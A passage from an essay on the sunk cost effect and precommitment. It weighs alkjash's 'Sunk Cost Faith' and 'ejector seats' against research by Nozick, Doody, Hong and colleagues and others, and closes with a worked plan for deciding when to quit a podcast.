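If you tend to forget your reasons, the obvious remedy is to record them. In an article on the news site Quartz, Baliga calls relying on sunk costs "second best" and says remembering more is better. In the numerical example, the forgetful investor would double their average gain, from 0.67 to 1.33, by keeping a note of the project's value.

Software teams have the same problem when people leave. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) warns that newcomers who don't know the reasons for a past decision can only accept or change it blindly. It advises keeping records short, because nobody reads or updates long ones.

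A note made at the time is also more trustworthy than memory. Eyster and colleagues review experiments in which people wrongly remembered predicting what later happened, and others in which people sincerely explained choices they had not made. If you wrote a few lines in the first week of a project about what you expected from it and why, you could later check whether new information has undermined any of those reasons or whether you are just bored.

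## Learning to finish, and fixing in advance when to quit

A note of your old reasons is little help if they were bad, and alkjash is writing for people who plan badly. alkjash tells them to finish their bad plans anyway, as training, because only plans they have carried through give them the data to make better ones. Gwern similarly suggests in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that sunk cost bias may be useful to individuals because it encourages learning.

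### Practising on bad plans

A habitual quitter most needs data on their own doubts. Someone who drops every project they come to doubt never finds out whether the doubts were right. Finishing a few of these projects is enough to learn that. If half their doubts are mistaken, finishing five doubted projects gives them a 97% chance that at least one turns out well. If only a tenth are mistaken, the chance is 41%. Five disappointments in a row would therefore be decent evidence that they should listen to their doubts.

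This is a reason to run an experiment with small projects, not to have faith in every plan. A bad plan to cook every recipe in a book takes a few weekends, while a bad plan to do a PhD takes years and yields one data point. alkjash also overstates the need to finish. If you allowed 20 hours for each of ten chapters and the first took 45, you already know your schedule is wrong.

alkjash sets a much smaller practice task for people who often give up halfway. They pick a completely useless activity that takes about five minutes and do it every day for a week, against a timer. alkjash doesn't explain why it should be useless, but presumably the point is to remove every motive except having said you would do it, as when someone stacks and unstacks coins each evening.

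The seven-day coin-stacking exercise may teach you to keep a small promise when you don't feel like it. But it involves almost no planning, so it can't supply the data that the training argument needs. You have no schedule to get wrong and no bad news to absorb months into the work, and your values have little time to change in a week. alkjash offers no evidence that people who complete the exercise go on to finish longer projects such as novels.

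This kind of training also raises the critic's worry that if you adopt a fallacy on purpose, which LessWrong readers class among the "Dark Arts", you may lose the ability to judge it. Someone who has practised Sunk Cost Faith for six months may begin to think it a waste of time, but they have trained themselves to override exactly this kind of doubt about a plan they have adopted. Apparent success is also hard to interpret, because people who have ground through a dull project may persuade themselves that they enjoyed it, like the basketball fan in Eyster and colleagues' theory.

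A partial remedy is to decide on the test before you start. You could commit to finishing your next five small projects, write down what you expect from each, and have a friend compare the results with your forecasts.

### One person as 365 agents

alkjash uses an earlier essay, *The Solitaire Principle*, to explain why anyone would need a bias to do what they have already decided to do. The essay treats a person as a loose coalition of agents with different beliefs and values. If you died each night and a new version of you woke up the next morning, you would be 365 weakly connected agents over a year, and a long project would need their cooperation.

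In one of alkjash's cases, today's agent wants to write a novel, but it will get written only if each of the year's 365 daily agents writes a page. She thinks this is hopeless and watches Netflix. She is right to, because even if each agent were 99% reliable, independently of the others, the chance that all 365 would write their pages would be under 3% (0.99^365).

In another case, 300 pages out of a possible 365 are enough. Today's agent expects only half the others to write, so she doesn't bother either. Her expectations matter a great deal here, because the chance of reaching 300 pages is about 16% if each agent writes with a probability of 80%, but about 94% if the probability is 85%. A modest gain in reliability makes success likely, and then each agent has a reason to write because the others probably will. This is the best argument for a habit of following through. It also shows why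 alkjash wants plans to be fault-tolerant, since a novel is feasible if it can survive 65 missed days but not if it needs a page every day.

A commenter on the essay replied by imagining an agent called K, who has no particular faith in her other selves. On the first day, she estimates that writing a novel is the best use of her time and writes one three-hundredth of it. Her later selves redo the estimate and often reach the same answer, because the first one was reasonable. They finish the novel after 753 days, having done other valuable things along the way. K would have stopped for something more important. If she had never finished the novel, she would have accepted that she lacked the information to foresee that.

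K re-judges her project constantly, but a low estimate only makes her skip a day of writing, whereas people who follow the first-doubt rule give up the whole novel. Because she writes on only 40% of days, she would produce about 145 pages in a year. That pace suits projects that can wait, but not someone with a funding or exam deadline. K's approach also requires mostly consistent estimates, which someone whose moods swing for months at a time may not have.

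### Ejector seats

alkjash calls the exits to be built into later plans "ejector seats", and explained the term in the comments. An ejector seat is a rule that you write into a plan at the start and that sets out when you may quit or change it. One example concerns leg day, the gym session for training the legs: the Super Bowl is not a valid excuse for skipping it, but your grandmother's funeral is.

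If you skip leg day because you are exhausted, you can't tell afterwards whether exhaustion was your reason or your excuse. alkjash thinks the damage comes from this suspicion, which may lead you to conclude that you are not someone who keeps promises. Skipping for a funeral doesn't raise the suspicion if you decided in January that funerals would be an exception, because you can't have invented the rule to get out of today's workout. The rest of the 365 agents then have no reason to think you less reliable.

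alkjash's other example is a student who makes a preliminary decision to attend MIT, unless Harvard accepts them or another university offers much better financial aid. The student has already considered everything else and won't think about it again. This rule could be tighter, since a wavering student can argue about "much better" but not about "at least $10,000 a year better". It also makes no provision for news that nobody anticipated, such as MIT closing the department. An exit for all surprises would let almost any excuse through. A sensible compromise is for a surprise to trigger a review of the plan, with quitting as one possible result.

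### Binding yourself and believing in the plan

An ejector seat is one form of precommitment, which means binding your later choices in advance. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a tendency to honour sunk costs can be another. *Interrogating the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (Story, 2022) gives a simple version. On Friday you think you should go to a concert on Saturday because it will be educational, but you expect to have trouble leaving the couch. If you know you hate wasting money, you can buy the ticket on Friday to make it more likely that you'll go. Showing the ticket to a doubtful friend may also convince them you are coming.

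In the two lectures of *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) explains such temptations with the work of the psychologist George Ainslie. People value a reward less the further off it is, and its value may rise so steeply as it gets close that they briefly value a small early reward more than a large later one. For example, suppose you value each reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in days, and you can have either a reward of 4 on day 10 or a reward of 10 on day 14.

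| | Small reward (4 on day 10) | Large reward (10 on day 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Value on day 0 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Value on day 10 | 4 | 2 |

On day 0 you plan to wait, but on day 10 you give in. If giving in also carried a penalty of more than 2 on day 10, you would wait. The pain of wasting an expensive ticket could be that penalty.

Nozick asks why your preference on day 0 should count for more than your preference on day 10. He suggests that the period of temptation is unrepresentative, because it is shorter than the time you spend preferring the large reward, and because people who take the small reward soon regret it, while people who wait stay glad they did. This is a better reason for siding with a past self than alkjash gives, but it can also favour quitting. If you were keen on a thesis for one weekend in January and have disliked it for most of the 14 months since, your enthusiasm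 was unrepresentative.

The obvious reply to Nozick's use of sunk costs is that a bias can be useful without being rational. Doody (2020), in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, notes that buying a gym membership to make yourself exercise may be sensible even if honouring sunk costs is irrational, because you are exploiting a weakness you know you have. The weakness is also indiscriminate, since once you have bought a ticket, you feel as much pressure to go when you have flu as when you are feeling lazy.

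Whether you should want such a pull depends on why you bought the ticket, and Doody separates two cases. In "Binding", you find opera boring but want to become someone who likes it, so you buy a ticket to make yourself go even if you don't feel like it. In "Betting", you buy the ticket so that you can go if you feel like it. Staying at home defeats the ticket's purpose only in Binding. Doody thinks that at least as many of our preferences are like Betting as are like Binding, and that Britain and France were betting on Concorde, since they presumably wanted the plane only if it would be profitable.

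alkjash's faith doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also mixes up binding yourself to a plan with believing that the plan is good. You can think that a project is worth less than you hoped and still finish it because you want to be able to rely on yourself. That requires no faith in your past self's judgment, and it leaves your estimate of the project undistorted, which largely meets the "Dark Arts" objection. Believing that your past self chose well is a claim about the project, and alkjash admits to having no justification for it.

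Unjustified belief may not even be very good at keeping people to their plans. Nozick doubts that he would feel reassured by someone who held a principle only because holding it reassures people. He would want them to think it correct. Similarly, a person who adopts Sunk Cost Faith because it is useful may abandon it when quitting looks more useful.

### Paying to persuade your future self

Hong, Huang and Zhao (2019), in *Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device*, model self-binding as a game between a person's present and future selves. These selves have present bias, which means they give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the model, someone with severe present bias may take on a cost today to signal to their future self that a project is likely to succeed.

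In a simplified version, suppose passing a course is worth 100 to you and will take 35 units of effort next month. Your chance of passing is equally likely to be 80% or 40%. You know which it is today, but you will have forgotten by next month. At any moment, you count everything in the future at half its value.

| Chance of passing | Value of next month's effort, as seen today | Value of the effort, as seen next month |
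|---|---|---|
| 80% | ½(80 − 35) = 22.5 | ½(80) − 35 = 5 |
| 40% | ½(40 − 35) = 2.5 | ½(40) − 35 = −15 |
| Forgotten (60% on average) | | ½(60) − 35 = −5 |

Today you want your future self to make the effort in either case. Next month, having forgotten your chances, you would give up. Leaving yourself a cheerful note wouldn't help, because you would be tempted to write it at 40% as well as at 80%. But suppose you can pay a non-refundable fee of 10 today. The fee is worth paying to secure 22.5 but not to secure 2.5, so you pay only if your chance is 80%. Next month you see the receipt, infer that your prospects are good, and carry on.

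The inference is the same as in Baliga and Ely's model, except that here you incur the sunk cost partly to leave the evidence. This also exposes a weakness in writing down your reasons, since you can exaggerate in a note without giving anything up. Hong and colleagues find that when present bias is milder, sunk costs can instead help the selves coordinate, which is close to the problem of the 365 agents. The results of their laboratory experiment fit the model. Jain and Chen (2022), in *Sunk Cost Bias and Time Inconsistency*, also found experimentally that sunk costs could leave people better off by getting them to put in more effort.

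These results make the sunk cost effect look less foolish for people with poor self-control, but they defend it less well for people with poor judgment. If you are overconfident, you will pay the fee when your chance of success is 40% because you believe it is 80%, and you will later mistake the payment for evidence that your chance was good.

### Do limits set in advance work?

Research on limits set in advance is mostly about people who persist too long, whereas alkjash's readers quit too early. It is still relevant to ejector seats, which are supposed to get people out of bad plans. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that setting a minimum target beforehand made people less likely to stay with a failing course of action, but later results are more mixed.

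*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives, who showed a strong bias towards continuing with failing new products. Committing at launch to a rule they had written themselves did not help much. Committing to a predetermined rule worked better, and handing the decision to someone new worked marginally better still, though no method removed the bias completely. This weakens the case for alkjash's ejector seats, which are rules that people write for themselves.

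A rule can encourage people to continue if they only just miss the target. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a case about a new car valve that had a 23.75% market share two years after launch. Some students read that the share had to be at least 25%. Of those given this rule, 73% chose to continue, compared with 51% of the others. The difference was clearest among students who had inherited the product from another manager (69% compared with 36%), so bringing in a new decision-maker doesn't reliably prevent this either. In a second experiment, the rule was to terminate the product if its share fell below 10%. The share was 9.5%, and 60% of the students who read the rule continued anyway.

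Liang's explanation is that people treat the minimum as a target, one easier than the company's real goal, and try harder when a target is close. The students had not chosen the rule or promised to obey it, so the result may not carry over to personal plans. But a novelist who has resolved to stop if ten agents reject the book might still take the tenth rejection as encouragement and continue.

The wording of a rule seems to matter as well. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007), in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, studied if-then plans, which link a specific situation to a specific response. They had 183 people in Hamburg choose a strategy for a general-knowledge test and justify it in writing, a step known to make people cling to their choice. Some then told themselves only that they would work with the best strategy. Others added an if-then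 plan for disappointing feedback. Some of them planned to switch strategies, and the rest planned to think about how things had been going.

After 20 screens of questions, everyone learned that they had done rather poorly on the first ten. By then, half had seen their results improve over the latest ten screens, and the other half had seen them get worse. The table shows how many changed strategy.

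| What people told themselves | Results getting worse | Results improving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| Use the best strategy | 39% | 36% |
| The same, and switch if feedback disappoints | 58% | 57% |
| The same, and think if feedback disappoints | 70% | 35% |

A general intention to do the sensible thing had almost no effect. The plan to switch made people more willing to change, but they did so just as often when things were improving as when they were getting worse. Only people who had planned to think took the recent trend into account. In a second study, time pressure strengthened the effect of a plan to switch but not that of a plan to think. So a review is better for someone who can study the figures calmly, and a fixed exit is safer for someone who will have to decide in a hurry.

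The experiment is a limited guide to quitting. Each group had only about 23 people. The feedback was fake and the strategies made no difference to anyone's score, so people who switched were more flexible but not more correct. They also lost nothing by switching, unlike someone who gives up a half-written book.

Limits on spending can make people stop too early. Heath (1995) argued that people set mental budgets for projects and tend to quit when they reach them, even if finishing would still be worthwhile. Suppose you allow 100 hours for a qualification that is worth 40 hours of your time, perhaps because you overestimated its value at the start. After 100 hours, you need ten more. If you quit, you give up something worth 40 hours to save 10. Baliga and Ely's students made much the same mistake when they added up the whole cost of a project of known value. A quitting rule should therefore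 depend on what remains to be spent and gained.

### A plan with exits

Suppose Ana wants to make 20 podcast episodes about the history of her town, at ten hours each, and to release one a fortnight from 1 February. Before starting, she writes down four rules:

- She will review the podcast on 25 May, just after episode 9 comes out, and won't consider quitting before then.
- She will stop at the review if episodes 6 to 8 average fewer than 100 downloads each in their first fortnight, or if she has disliked the work in more than half of her weekly notes.
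- She may pause earlier for illness, a death in the family or a change in her working hours. Any other serious surprise brings the review forward.
- Boredom on a given evening, one unkind comment, a better idea for a podcast and having already missed an episode do not count as excuses.

Ana based the download figure on the work that will remain at the review, which is 11 episodes, or 110 hours. She thinks that 100 listeners would justify that time but that a smaller audience would not. She doesn't count the 90 hours she will already have spent. She averages the downloads of three episodes so that one unlucky week doesn't decide the matter. She keeps weekly notes so that a passing mood doesn't decide it either, since a dull evening in March is noise but ten bad weeks out of 16 probably aren't. She doesn't accept a missed episode as an excuse to quit, because people who break a resolution slightly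 tend to abandon the rest of it.

Ana also gives the rules to a friend, who will check the figures and make the decision on 25 May. They agree that an average of 96 counts as a failure. If Ana would want to carry on at 96, she should set the minimum at 90 now, and still stop if the average is 89.
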